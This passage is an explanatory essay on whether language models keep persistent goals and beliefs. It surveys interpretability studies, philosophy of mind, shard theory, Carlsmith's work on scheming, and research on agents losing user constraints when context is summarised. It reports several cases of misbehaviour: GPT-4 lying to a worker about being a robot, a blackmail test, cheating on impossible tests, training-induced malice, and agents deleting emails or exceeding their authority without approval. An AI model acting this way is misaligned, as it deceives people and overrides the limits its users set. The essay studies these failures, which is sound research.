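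Seven of the models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, had a sum of zero. They answered that they had a number, then answered no to all ten. Four more were within 0.05 of zero. One of these has a published sum of −0.005, which must be a mistake, since rates can't be negative. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.64. Only the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085) and two sizes of Llama 3.1 (0.98 and 1.195) came close to one.

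A model that had really picked a number would have a sum near one for every range, but a sum near one for a single range does not prove that the model picked a number. Huang and colleagues tested the same GPT-4o model on other ranges, and its sum was 2.18 for 1 to 3, 2.025 for 1 to 9, and 0.08 for 1 to 20. Its good score for 1 to 10 was therefore luck.

When these models did say yes, it was usually to 7, which is also a favourite among people. With the randomness of its word choice set close to zero, GPT-4o said yes to 7 in 89.5% of conversations, to 6 in 8.5%, and to 8 in 0.5%. That is close to how a model would answer if it picked 7 every time, but it leaves open whether GPT-4o had chosen 7 before the question came.

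Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, distinguishes a choice made before the question from one made in answering it. Every conversation contains exactly the same text until the question arrives, so the model's internal state is the same in all of them. One conversation can't contain a hidden 7 while another contains a hidden 3. If the final answers vary, the variation must have come in afterwards, when the software picked among the possible tokens at random. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for treating a later report of a choice as evidence that the model had already made it. The question itself adds text and changes the state, so even an answer that never varies reveals only what the model favours once asked.

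So whatever made GPT-4o say yes to 7 was the same in every conversation. It could have been an active pattern or just a tendency stored in the weights. The test cannot distinguish between these, but it does rule out what people normally mean by thinking of a number, which is making a choice that could have gone differently on that occasion.

Two further games in the same study are weaker evidence than Huang and colleagues suggest. In one, the model had to think of an object and answer questions such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, which they attribute to the lack of a lasting object. But GPT-4o still contradicted itself in 145 of 200 games when they named the object at every step and supplied the correct rankings, and the lack of a lasting object cannot explain those failures.

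The other game is a magic trick. The model is told to think of four numbers, repeat the sequence, shuffle it, set one number aside and discard the rest until a single number remains. The steps guarantee that this number matches the one set aside. The largest Llama 3.1 model got a match in 26% of attempts, and the other models did worse when they had to answer directly. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, got a match in all 150 attempts. But the trick works for any four numbers, so R1 could have invented them at the end and then worked through the steps in its written reasoning. Its success therefore doesn't show whether it had any numbers in mind at the start.

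### A secret that exists nowhere in the text

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, argue that no amount of capability would let an agent host Hangman reliably if it sees only the public conversation. Suppose the visible pattern is "_at", both "cat" and "hat" are still possible, and the player guesses "c". The host must say yes if its word is "cat" and no if its word is "hat". But the agent sees the same text in both cases, so it has the same probability of saying yes and can't reliably be right in both.

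They present this as proof that such an agent cannot keep a secret hidden from the player and also stick to it. But the proof assumes that the secret could have been either word. A program with "hat" built in would answer every guess consistently without any memory, and the player still wouldn't know the word. The argument does show that an agent can't keep a secret that differs between two games with the same public text. This agrees with Shkolnikov's point about numbers, and it holds for any model, however capable, if the software gives it only the public text.

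Baldelli and colleagues tested this by letting a game run for four turns and then copying it into several branches. In one branch they asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others they asked whether the word was a particular candidate that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had revealed and rejected the rest. Four open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families, playing from the public text alone, passed in 2% to 12% of their games. The larger GPT-OSS model often confirmed several words for the same game.

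The models passed 82% to 98% of games when the software kept their private reasoning from turn to turn, so that the chosen word stayed in the context. They did about as well with a short private note that they rewrote each turn, passing 76% to 100%. With four commercial-style memory systems, they passed only 0% to 14%, because those systems are built to retrieve what the two parties have said, and neither had said the chosen word.

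However, keeping the reasoning in the context does not guarantee that a state recorded there will control the model's answers. In a second task, the model plays a patient with a particular illness while a medical student asks about symptoms. Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter version passed only 16% of the time, even with its private reasoning available.

All the models in these two studies date from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Baldelli and colleagues also saw the public chat products of those three fail at Hangman. Newer models may be better at noticing the problem and saying so. They could also pass if their software keeps the reasoning, but that would be a change in the conditions, not in the model.

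### Words that a model has planned

Models do settle some things before they write them. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line, patterns for the words "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The model then wrote a line ending in "rabbit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they put in a pattern for "green", the line ended in "green", and the words before it changed to fit.

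At the line break, the model formed a plan that the text did not yet contain, and it used that plan several tokens later. Later tokens could reach the plan through attention to that position, so nothing had to stay active in between. This is a small, clear case of a state that lasts by being stored, although the server could delete the cache and recompute the same plan from the first line of the poem.

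Models probably plan rhymes but not secret numbers because training rewards them for predicting text. The first line of a couplet limits how the second can end, and a writer has to steer towards that ending from the start, so working out the candidates early helps a model predict the second line. When a person in a story says "I've thought of a number", nothing in the text reveals which one, so a model that settled on 7 would predict less well than one that gave every number a suitable probability. On this account, the models in the number game failed because they had learned to predict people with secrets without learning to hold a secret themselves.

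Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether a model can use its earlier activations to judge what it meant to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), he inserted an unrelated word into the model's reply, such as "bread" in an exchange about a crooked painting, and then asked the model whether it had intended the word. Normally the model answered that the word was an accident. But if he had added the pattern for "bread" to its activations at earlier tokens, the model more often said it had intended the word and made up a reason for it.

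The text was the same with and without the added pattern, so rereading it could not have produced the difference. Like Beckmann and Butlin's edit of the cache, this is stronger evidence that stored activations carry information forward than the rhyme example is. It is less clear that the model was remembering an intention. The added pattern may just have made bread seem relevant to the conversation, so the word no longer looked like a mistake. In ordinary use nobody adds patterns by hand, so the experiment is weak evidence of what the cache normally carries.

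Models also store running results when they track things. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) describes experiments in which six open models had to count items or follow objects as they changed places. The researchers replaced the activations at the boundary after an opening stretch of text with activations from a different prompt. The model then placed the objects where the other prompt had put them, yet it still correctly reported the step that differed between the two prompts, in all 48 cases. So the model relied on a stored running result for the objects' locations and on the text itself for the step.

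### Beliefs and decisions in the activations

The agent that watched a server had a correct belief after every reading. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) found that small trained transformers hold such beliefs internally. They trained the models on sequences from simple random processes whose underlying condition was hidden from the model. When there are three possible conditions, a belief's three probabilities can be plotted as a point in a triangle. For one of these processes, the correct beliefs after all the possible sequences form a fractal. The team fitted a linear map from the model's activations to the triangle, and the same fractal appeared.

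In another process, some beliefs imply the same probabilities for the next token and differ only in the probabilities they imply for later tokens. The activations differed between these beliefs too, as Shalizi and Crutchfield's definition of a causal state requires.

The textbook formula computes each new belief from the previous one. A transformer can't do it quite that way, because the last layer's result at one token does not feed into the first layer at the next. It has to build the belief again at every token from the text and the cache. Each belief is still as definite as the formula's.

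The counting experiments show that a successful probe can mislead researchers about a large model's internal state, just as a failed one can. In all six models, a linear probe could recover the running count from the last token of the prompt, at every depth the researchers checked. Transplanting the whole final-layer state from another prompt changed the first token of the answer to match, but transplanting only the part that the probe was reading never did. So the probe had found a real trace of the count, but not the part of the state that determined the answer.

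Decisions seem to appear later than beliefs do. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) concerns models that must rely on one of two documents with conflicting answers. In a Qwen model, a probe on the tokens of the answer scored 0.994 at identifying the chosen document, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It still identified the chosen document when the researchers swapped the order of the two. Probes did much worse at the end of the prompt and at the first token of the response. The choice could also be read clearly in a Gemma model during the answer.

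The outcome may still have been settled before then. If the software always takes the most probable token, the prompt already determines which document will win, just as two numbers determine their product before anyone multiplies them. Someone who inspected the model at the end of the prompt might find no decision in it and still be able to predict the decision by running the model. This case matters for the claim that goals are rebuilt on each occasion, because it distinguishes what a system is certain to do from what it currently represents.

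### From one turn to the next

Most of these experiments cover a few sentences, and the evidence that a mood or intention stays active over several turns is even weaker. In Beckmann and Butlin's conversation, the conscious-sounding character seemed to lapse during each of the user's messages. In the blackmail test, activation of the "desperate" vector was high while the model planned its threat and dropped when the model then answered a friendly email from the chief executive. A person who had just sent a blackmail note would probably still be tense while answering the next email.

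Something more like temperament does last. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 before and after the training that turned it into an assistant. After that training, the model had more activity for "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy" just before it replied, and less for "playful" and "exuberant". The shift was similar for neutral and upsetting questions, with a correlation of 0.90. This disposition is in the weights and needs no memory of earlier conversations.

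A model's decisions are more likely to last if it is given its earlier written reasoning again. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, gave models Korean-language dilemmas from student life and required them to sort the information into facts, inferences and emotional signals before choosing an action. They then presented the problem again, with or without the model's first structured answer. In a group of 12 newer models, the second choice differed from the first in 38.5% of comparisons without the earlier answer and in 6.9% with it.

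The structured answer includes the chosen action, so some models may simply have copied it. Others did not, since reversal rates ranged from almost zero to about 85% even when models could see their earlier answer. Lee and Park measured consistency, not the quality of the choices, and one of them has applied for patents on the method. But when they ran the models repeatedly from a fixed record of facts, inferences and emotional signals, the models chose the same action nearly every time. Most of the instability came from the step before, in which a model rereads the same situation and gives a different account of it.

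## If states are re-formed each time, what do "goal" and "belief" describe?

A software company gives a coding agent a function that converts dates and asks it to make 30 automated tests pass. One test contains a mistake, so no correct function can pass it. The agent could edit that test, or make the function return the expected answer for that test's input. Instead it repairs the function, reports that 29 tests pass, and explains what is wrong with the remaining one. It has behaved this way on earlier jobs, and the engineer who supervises it says it wants its code to pass the tests honestly.

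She means something that was true of the agent before this job and will still be true next week. But the experiments on language models found little sign of intentions that stay active from one turn to the next. If the agent forms new intentions for each job, what does her remark describe?

### Four answers about the coding agent

The goal might be a stored item that the agent consults. The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a similar view about people. According to Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991), Fodor thought beliefs are real only if someone could find them in the brain, as formulas in a language of thought.

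It might instead be a disposition. On this view, wanting to pass the tests honestly is a tendency to repair code, report failures and leave the tests alone when the occasion arises. Gilbert Ryle is the classic defender of this approach to the mind. Eric Schwitzgebel has developed a version that includes tendencies to think and feel as well as to act.

Dennett holds that a goal is a pattern in behavior, which an observer finds by treating the system as a rational agent and predicting what it will do. Philosophers call views of this kind interpretationism. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) explain in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and does not require consciousness or intelligence. It also does not require any particular neuron to correspond to the belief.

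Finally, the remark could be a convenient falsehood. Paul Churchland takes this line about people, arguing that beliefs do not exist at all.

| What the goal is | While the agent is idle | When conditions are new |
|---|---|---|
| A stored item | The item is still there, and an engineer could in principle find and edit it | The agent consults the same item, so it should serve the same end in unfamiliar ways |
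| A disposition | The tendency remains, though nothing is happening | The usual conduct follows if the new conditions trigger the tendency, and otherwise anything may happen |
| A pattern in conduct | The pattern covers a long stretch of conduct, so an idle hour does not end it | Predictions based on the goal should keep doing better than chance, with some errors |
| A convenient falsehood | There is no goal, and there was none while the agent worked | Past success gives no assurance about the next prediction |

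The engineer's remark may need more than one of these answers. The request to make the tests pass is a stored item, written in the prompt. If she replaces it with a request to make the function faster, the agent will work on speed. "Honestly" is harder to classify because the prompt doesn't mention honesty.

An agent can also form intentions that nobody supplied. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how models given a goal in a prompt can act on sub-goals that emerge in context. In one of OpenAI's safety tests, GPT-4 asked a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block automated programs. The worker jokingly asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse, then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. GPT-4 had been given the goal of getting past the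 puzzle, but it formed the intention to deceive the worker during the exchange.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) ask whether language models have internal representations and robust dispositions to act. They argue that the models meet key conditions from several theories of representation. Both questions matter for the coding agent, because a model that can write a convincing story about an honest programmer presumably represents honesty somehow, but it might still cheat on the tests.

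The falsehood answer has trouble explaining why the remark is convenient. According to Dennett, everyone in this dispute, including Churchland, accepts that talk of beliefs and desires predicts human behaviour very reliably. False theories can predict well. Engineers use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's for most purposes, and they know that its errors are tiny at ordinary speeds. But to treat the engineer's remark the same way, we would need to know under what conditions it works and why. That would mean describing the agent's tendencies, so the falsehood answer ends up close to the dispositional one.

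### A pattern without lasting parts

Dennett's best example of a pattern comes from the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It runs on a grid of squares, each either on or off, and time advances in ticks. A square's state at the next tick depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the square stays as it is. If three are on, the square will be on at the next tick, and with any other number it will be off.

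When three squares in a horizontal row are on, the middle one has two neighbours on, so it stays on. The end ones have only one each, so they turn off. The squares directly above and below the middle one have three each, so they turn on, and the row becomes a column. At the next tick it becomes a row again.

A shape called the glider has five squares on. Four ticks later, the same shape appears one square further along the diagonal. No square has moved, because squares only switch on and off. Yet an observer can follow a glider across the grid and predict that another shape, the eater, will destroy it within four ticks, without calculating the state of any square. The prediction can fail if debris gets in the way.

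Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than listing every item. Gliders in Conway's Game of Life meet this test, even though the game's rule produces each one afresh at every tick. So if an agent re-forms its goal each time, that does not show that the goal is unreal, or even that it fails to persist.

But a glider is gone for good if someone switches off every square for one tick, while the coding agent is just as honest after an idle weekend. Describing the agent's conduct doesn't explain what brings its honesty back.

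Fodor would expect to find the goal inside the agent, perhaps partly hidden by noise. Dennett replies that many small details can produce an orderly result without any inner copy of the order. A bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics although nothing in the wing represents them. Selection produced the wing, and training might similarly leave an agent with many small habits that together make it honest.

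### What reinforcement strengthens

Shard theory is an attempt to explain how this could happen. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 as an account of human values, with AI systems that learn by reinforcement also in mind. They define a value as a context-dependent influence on decisions.

The overview *Shard Theory* illustrates the mechanism with a baby and a lollipop. At birth, most of the connections in the baby's cortex are random, and so is much of what it does. Eventually a lollipop ends up on its tongue, and the sugar activates an innate reward circuit. The circuit doesn't distinguish the computations that led to the lollipop from the others, so it strengthens whatever was active in roughly the last half-minute. One of these computations may be a rule such as "if there is a bright red disc in the middle of view, reach for it". That rule is then more likely to run the next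 time a red disc appears.

Rewards can also link computations together. If the baby's crying once brought a lollipop into view, the reward strengthens the crying as well as the reaching, and the baby comes to respond even when no lollipop is visible yet. Accidental movements are strengthened too, but they seldom help bring about the next reward, so they don't build up as much. A shard is a collection of computations that grew out of similar rewards. It runs in certain contexts and steers behaviour when it does.

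Reward shapes these values but does not become the thing valued. It strengthened computations that involved lollipops, so the shard steers towards lollipops rather than towards stimulation of the reward circuit. The overview uses this to explain why most people avoid heroin even though they know how strongly it would stimulate them. Their present values influence the decision, and a life that revolved around the drug would serve those values poorly.

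Suppose training rewarded the coding agent whenever its tests passed. The agent usually got the reward by finding the fault in the code, so training strengthened its habit of tracing failures to their causes. But training may also have strengthened a cruder tendency to do whatever makes a failing test pass. On ordinary jobs, both lead to the same actions, so nobody can tell them apart.

On the job with the faulty test they conflict. If context *c* gives influence *i* the strength *wᵢ*(*c*), and that influence favours action *a* by *vᵢ*(*a*), we can write a simple version of the theory as

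score(*a*, *c*) = Σᵢ *wᵢ*(*c*) *vᵢ*(*a*)

Let the fault-finding habit give an honest report 2 points and cheating none, and let the cruder tendency do the reverse. On a calm morning their strengths are 3 and 1, and honesty wins by 6 to 2. After ten failed attempts and an impatient message, the strengths might be 1 and 3, and cheating wins by 6 to 2. (The emotion vectors that changed how often Claude cheated on impossible programming tasks could be influences of this sort.)

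An agent with one fixed goal works differently. It chooses the action with the highest expected value,

score(*a*) = Σ P(outcome | *a*) *U*(outcome)

and the function *U*, which says how good each outcome is, stays the same on every occasion. New information can change its decision by changing the probabilities. Ten failures and an impatient message matter only if they make some outcome more or less likely.

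The overview argues that shards fit people better. One of its examples is a drinker who alternates between binges and carefully avoiding the bar. His other values keep him away from alcohol, but once he is near it, the drinking shard takes over. Another is a woman who turns down a place at a prestigious law school because she thinks it would make her more selfish. Her case is weaker evidence, since an agent with a fixed goal would also have reason to avoid anything that might replace that goal. The drinker is harder to explain with a fixed function, because he seems to rank the same evening differently depending on where he is.

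Shard theory allows for goals that look unified. According to the overview, capable shards bargain, and if they bargained perfectly, the person would act roughly as if she were maximising a blend of their goals. The shards might also settle on a common rule, much as people look for a moral principle that fits all their intuitions. But the rule has to satisfy each shard only in the contexts where that shard operates, so the bargain doesn't determine how the person acts outside those contexts.

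The theory is speculative. The overview says it has no good explanation of how people get better at learning from their mistakes as they grow older, since a crude reward circuit should not improve with age. It also says the whole research programme is unlikely to succeed, but argues that its rivals have little support either.

### A goal slot or a tangle

In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether an AI system might behave well in training in order to gain power later, Joe Carlsmith draws a related distinction between clean and messy goal-directedness. A system with clean goal-directedness has a "goal slot" and a separate engine that can pursue whatever the slot contains, using a model of the world and the ability to reason about means and ends. In a system with messy goal-directedness, behavior that looks purposeful comes from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that different situations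 trigger. It is hard to say which parts are goals and which are beliefs or skills.

Messy systems tend to be what Carlsmith calls "sphex-ish", after a wasp reputed to repeat its routines mechanically. They appear to pursue a goal, but this behavior breaks down when their inputs change slightly. He treats this as a matter of degree and puts people somewhere in the middle. A person can reason her way through an unfamiliar task, but she may also reach into the cookie jar without having decided to.

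An agent that has to handle many kinds of task needs explicit reasoning about how to achieve things, but good instincts are often better for speed in a narrow field. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often outperform one who reasons about every trade, although the same rules might fail him if he moved to cryptocurrency.

Carlsmith uses two applicants for a factory farm job to illustrate how values and abilities can mix. Bob cares deeply about animals and wants the job so he can donate his wages to animal charities. Fred is indifferent to animals and loves doing the work efficiently. They are equally intelligent and fit, but Fred will probably do the job better, because Bob's compassion will slow him down however hard he tries.

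The coding agent seems to have features of both designs. Its prompt works rather like a goal slot, as the switch from correctness to speed showed. Its honesty may be harder to separate from its other abilities, because the habit of tracing a failed test to its cause helps make the agent both honest and good at programming. Training that removed the honesty might also make it a worse programmer.

This matters for Carlsmith's question about scheming. If a model has a goal slot, a small change in training could in principle give it a new goal that all its skills would immediately serve. A tangled model would need a more extensive change. A schemer also has to be ready to drop its good behaviour when the moment is right, so it needs explicit reasoning to control its habits. But Carlsmith does not find messiness very reassuring, since people are messy and some of them seek power successfully.

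He is not sure his distinction is entirely clear, because even the cleanest system is made of small computations that have no goals. He also describes an agnostic who says only that a trained model reliably gets high reward in training and won't predict what it will do elsewhere. People who talk about scheming go much further, since they assume that a goal inside the model explains its behavior in situations nobody has seen.

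### How context and training select a character

Shard theory builds an agent's traits from many small influences. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic start instead from whole characters. They say the general idea is not original to them.

A language model is first trained to predict text of every kind. Much of this text involves people with beliefs and purposes, so to predict it accurately, the model has to represent what such people would say next. It learns many characters, or personas, this way. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant. When a user chats with an AI system, the model is mainly continuing the Assistant's side of a dialogue.

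A trained response therefore counts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. We can write this as Bayes' rule:

P(character | response) ∝ P(response | character) × P(character)

Suppose a model treats the Assistant as 90% likely to be a careful programmer and 10% likely to be a malicious one. Developers then train it on an example in which the Assistant puts a security flaw into some code without being asked. If a careful programmer would do this 1% of the time and a malicious one 50% of the time, the probability that the Assistant is malicious rises to (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 85%. But if the user had requested insecure code for a class, both characters would probably have supplied it, and the probabilities would hardly have changed.

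In experiments, models trained to write insecure code in response to simple requests also began to produce text expressing a desire to harm people, even in conversations unrelated to programming. This broader change did not occur when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code.

Some evidence comes from models' internal activations. Marks and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues found a "toxic persona" feature in versions of GPT-4o that had become malicious in this way. The feature was also active on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up increased the bad behaviour, and turning it down reduced it. In another study, the direction that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters already existed before the later training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people. Emotional conversations could move a model away from the Assistant along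 this direction, making its replies less like the Assistant's.

On this view, "honest" describes the Assistant as "jealous" describes Othello, not Shakespeare. The weights can produce many characters but are strongly biased towards one of them. The context can strengthen or weaken that bias, and the trait appears only while the model is producing the character's words. An engineer might find a representation of honesty in the weights, but the model could use the same representation to write about any honest person, and the same weights could write dialogue for a cheat.

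Marks and colleagues do not claim that the Assistant's traits explain everything, and they describe a range of views about what else might have goals. At one extreme is the "shoggoth", an alien creature that plays the Assistant for its own purposes. At the other, the model is like an operating system that runs the character and has no goals of its own.

Some traits do appear outside the Assistant's lines. The team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a user's message in which the user flips a coin to choose between a task that Claude likes and one that it strongly dislikes. The model wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Before its later training, the model typically gave both results about equal probability across many variants of the message. This could mean that the model itself has preferences, or that the Assistant's traits have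 spread to other characters.

A system could deceive people even when none of its characters is lying. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to play Bob when asked about them and Alice the rest of the time. Bob's denial would be sincere, but the system would be deceiving people by switching to him. An inspector who examined only each character's honesty would miss this.

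A simple version of shard theory would predict that a habit of writing insecure code stays mainly in situations that resemble the training. The persona model predicts that it will spread to any situation in which a malicious person would behave differently, and the experiments support this. A supporter of shard theory could reply that the reward strengthened a general computation for malice that many contexts activate. But if the theory can explain any result this way, it isn't clear what it predicts.

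### When any conduct counts as a disposition

That worry applies to every dispositional account. If the coding agent cheats on its next job, the engineer can say that it is disposed to be honest except under a deadline. If it is then honest under a deadline, she can add that the exception applies only to code that handles dates. If she may describe the conditions as finely as she likes, she can always find a disposition that fits, but it will only restate what the agent did.

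Fixed goals can be abused in the same way. If a function *U* can rank whole histories, we can always choose one that ranks whatever history occurred highest, so any behaviour can be described as maximising some *U*.

Shard theory needs an independent check on which histories of rewards are acceptable. Its supporters point out that it rules some things out. For example, it gives no reason to expect people to become timid near tall sunflowers, because no plausible history of rewards would have produced that response. But someone could invent one, perhaps a history in which sunflowers remind people of peaceful places where they had no need to assert themselves.

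Dennett's account of patterns provides a better reply because it favors shorter descriptions. Suppose the engineer has records of 1,000 jobs, each marked honest or dishonest. Copying out the marks takes 1,000 bits. If the agent cheated on 20 jobs, she can write "honest, except on these" and identify each exception in 10 bits, which takes 200 bits plus the rule. With 100 exceptions scattered at random, this method would save nothing.

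Extra conditions are then acceptable when they make the whole description shorter. If all 20 cases of cheating followed at least ten failed attempts, "honest unless it has failed ten times" adds a few words but replaces the whole list of exceptions. Unlike the list, it also predicts what the agent will do on job 1,001.

Dennett argues that giving each record a short name, such as "F" for all 1,000 results, doesn't shorten the record, because the names have to belong to a general system. A system with a name for every possible record of 1,000 jobs needs names that are 1,000 bits long. A disposition that an engineer makes up to fit one case is like the name "F".

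She also doesn't have to identify every lapse. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a book by Dennett, points out that he discusses patterns in a single record, and that reproducing only the statistics is easier. For example, one can model a series of coin tosses by tossing another coin. Similarly, "honest on 98% of jobs" is a short and useful description even if nobody can predict which jobs will be the exceptions.

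The reply still leaves some choice about which goals to attribute. Dennett imagines two people who bet on the next item in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both get rich, and Dennett sees no reason to call either of them wrong. Two engineers could similarly attribute slightly different goals to the same agent. Shalizi and Crutchfield's smallest best predictor is unique, but only among those that make the best possible predictions, and people often settle for quicker predictions.

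Brevity also depends on what the observer already knows. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021) summarised Dennett's approach for alignment researchers. In response, Chris Leong mentioned a program that prints every number that meets 20 conditions and avoids 300 exceptions. This hardly looks like a goal. People would more readily accept it as one if they heard that the program was complying with a law, but "it complies with the law" is a short description only because the statute contains the long list.

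The interpretation can hide complexity too. With an elaborate enough code, someone could read an honest programmer's intentions into the flickering of a candle. Millhouse argues in *Really Real Patterns* that when a system really exhibits a pattern, a short program can compute the interpretation. This excludes the candle, because the code would have to contain all the structure of the intentions and so could not be short.

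The most serious failure is in predicting what the agent will do under new conditions. All the engineer's records might fit three descriptions equally well: "it wants its code to pass the tests honestly", "it avoids editing tests or faking results", and "it does what its reviewer will approve of". These descriptions are about equally short, but they predict different behavior on a job that no reviewer will ever look at, or where there is a way to cheat that the agent has not met before. The engineer cannot work out which one to believe by compressing the old records further.

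She can arrange some of those jobs and see what happens. But Rohin Shah, another researcher who responded to jbkjr, pointed out that the argument for catastrophic risk from AI concerns situations unlike any that people have observed. Even if a description in terms of goals has predicted a system's conduct perfectly so far, we would still need a reason to expect it to be right in a situation where it predicts disaster. jbkjr answered that one can require the description to hold in new conditions, but agreed that this takes further assumptions about how the system works and how it learned.

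For the coding agent, such assumptions might come from studying which habits its training rewarded. Engineers could also suppress a feature associated with deceitful characters and see whether the agent's work changes when it has reason to think nobody is checking. Such results could justify trusting the agent on a job that nobody can simulate in advance. That trust would be based on what produces the agent's behavior, which the engineer's short remark would summarize.

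## Can an agent pursue a goal over time if it is re-formed at each step?

AI agents already finish jobs that take people about two working days. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, estimates the length of the tasks an agent can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. In May 2026, it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Every token of such a job needs a fresh pass through the model, and the job may overflow the model's context several times, so something has to keep bringing the agent back to the same aim.

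Suppose a publisher asks an agent to translate a 40-chapter engineering manual into Spanish over several weeks. The editor adds that she must approve each chapter before it goes to the printer. Each session begins with an empty context, which the scaffold fills.

### Two ways back to the same aim

The agent can read its goal back from notes. For example, at the end of a session it might write "translate all 40 chapters; 11 done", and the scaffold then puts that line into the next context.

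An agent can also work out its goal again. If a session starts with a folder of 40 English chapters and 11 Spanish ones, the model will probably conclude that it should translate chapter 12 next, even without a note. The weights are the same as yesterday and the folder looks much the same, so the model arrives at the same goal.

Working out a decision again in each session is less reliable when there is more than one acceptable choice. For example, "bushing" can be translated into Spanish as *casquillo* or *buje*. If the model independently picks *casquillo* 95% of the time, the chance that it does so in all 20 sessions is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The agent can keep the term consistent by following a glossary entry or checking the finished chapters first.

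The editor's rule is harder to recover because nothing in the folder implies it. Like the manager's request about the old table, it lasts only if it is recorded.

A third way would be to keep training the model on what it learns during the job, which would change its weights. Most agents in use don't work this way, but *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) lists it alongside summaries and retrieval as a kind of memory that agents could use.

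### Writing, summarising, retrieving and resuming

On a long task, the agent takes notes, and the scaffold summarises the context when it gets too long, retrieves stored material and runs the model again on the result. Each of these steps can lose or alter the goal.

The agent can only read back what it wrote, and some of that may be wrong. Suppose it notes after a week that "approval is a formality". The next day's session won't remember how little evidence there was for this and may treat it as a fact about the job. Herd argues that an agent's effective alignment, meaning what it aims at in practice, could change in this way as beliefs accumulate in its memory. His examples of such beliefs range from which folder a report belongs in to "LLM agents are a type of person". This is a prediction, which he proposes testing.

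Researchers have studied summarising more. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until the user said so. After the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software replaced it with a summary and sent a message such as "continue". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary, but it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them afterwards.

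The summary kept the user's instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing (37%). In the other 47 sessions without the instruction, the agent left the emails alone, perhaps because its weights made it somewhat cautious. If so, the second way back worked in those 47 sessions and failed in the other 28.

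*The Missing Boundary* (2026) separates the effect of summarising from the effect of losing constraints in the summary. Agents whose summaries kept their constraints never exceeded their authority, while those whose summaries omitted them did so 87% of the time. In one case, the summary kept the goal of restoring a broken service and the option of returning to an earlier version, but left out the requirement to wait for the release owner's approval.

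Goals survive summarising better than rules do. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no internet access, and no wrapping the original in new code. On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth dropped 1.93, even though the summary prompt asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary drew on the previous one, so dropped rules did not return. Models varied widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.73.

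The timing of the summaries had no measurable effect on how well the two models with contexts of about a million tokens did the work. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can reread its files to see what it has built and what remains, but the rules existed only in the context. They suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the work, which doesn't include the rules. They don't show that losing a rule caused cheating, since the cheating in their runs began before the first summary.

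It is uncertain how often summaries drop users' rules in ordinary use. Wang and colleagues found that summarising programs kept only 17% of the constraints the researchers had inserted, but the study used mostly small open models and often built the long contexts by joining unrelated conversations. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions, in which the summaries kept 81% of 269 user constraints but lost 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone, compared with 6% of the specifications of what to build.

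Retrieval fails in a different way, because the scaffold usually fetches notes that resemble the current request, and a request about page layout may not resemble a rule about approval. The writer Gwern, commenting on Herd's essay in 2025, noticed that ChatGPT either had information from another session or didn't, with no vague recollection in between. If the scaffold fetches nothing, the agent lacks the partial memory that could prompt a person to check for a rule about printing.

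A model can fail to follow an instruction even when it receives the right text. Restating the instruction in the first message after the summary lowered the number of inbox sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, compared with none before the summary. The wording of the summarising prompt may also affect how a model treats its own earlier work. The prompt in *RECAP* (2026) asks for "a handoff summary for another agent that will resume the original task", so the model that resumes sees its earlier work presented as another agent's.

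Engineers can fix much of this. Wang and colleagues built a program that collects the user's constraints separately and attaches them to every summary, and it preserved over 90% of them. *RECAP* keeps the original task prompt word for word. Either method would have kept the editor's rule in the translating agent's context.

### Otto's notebook

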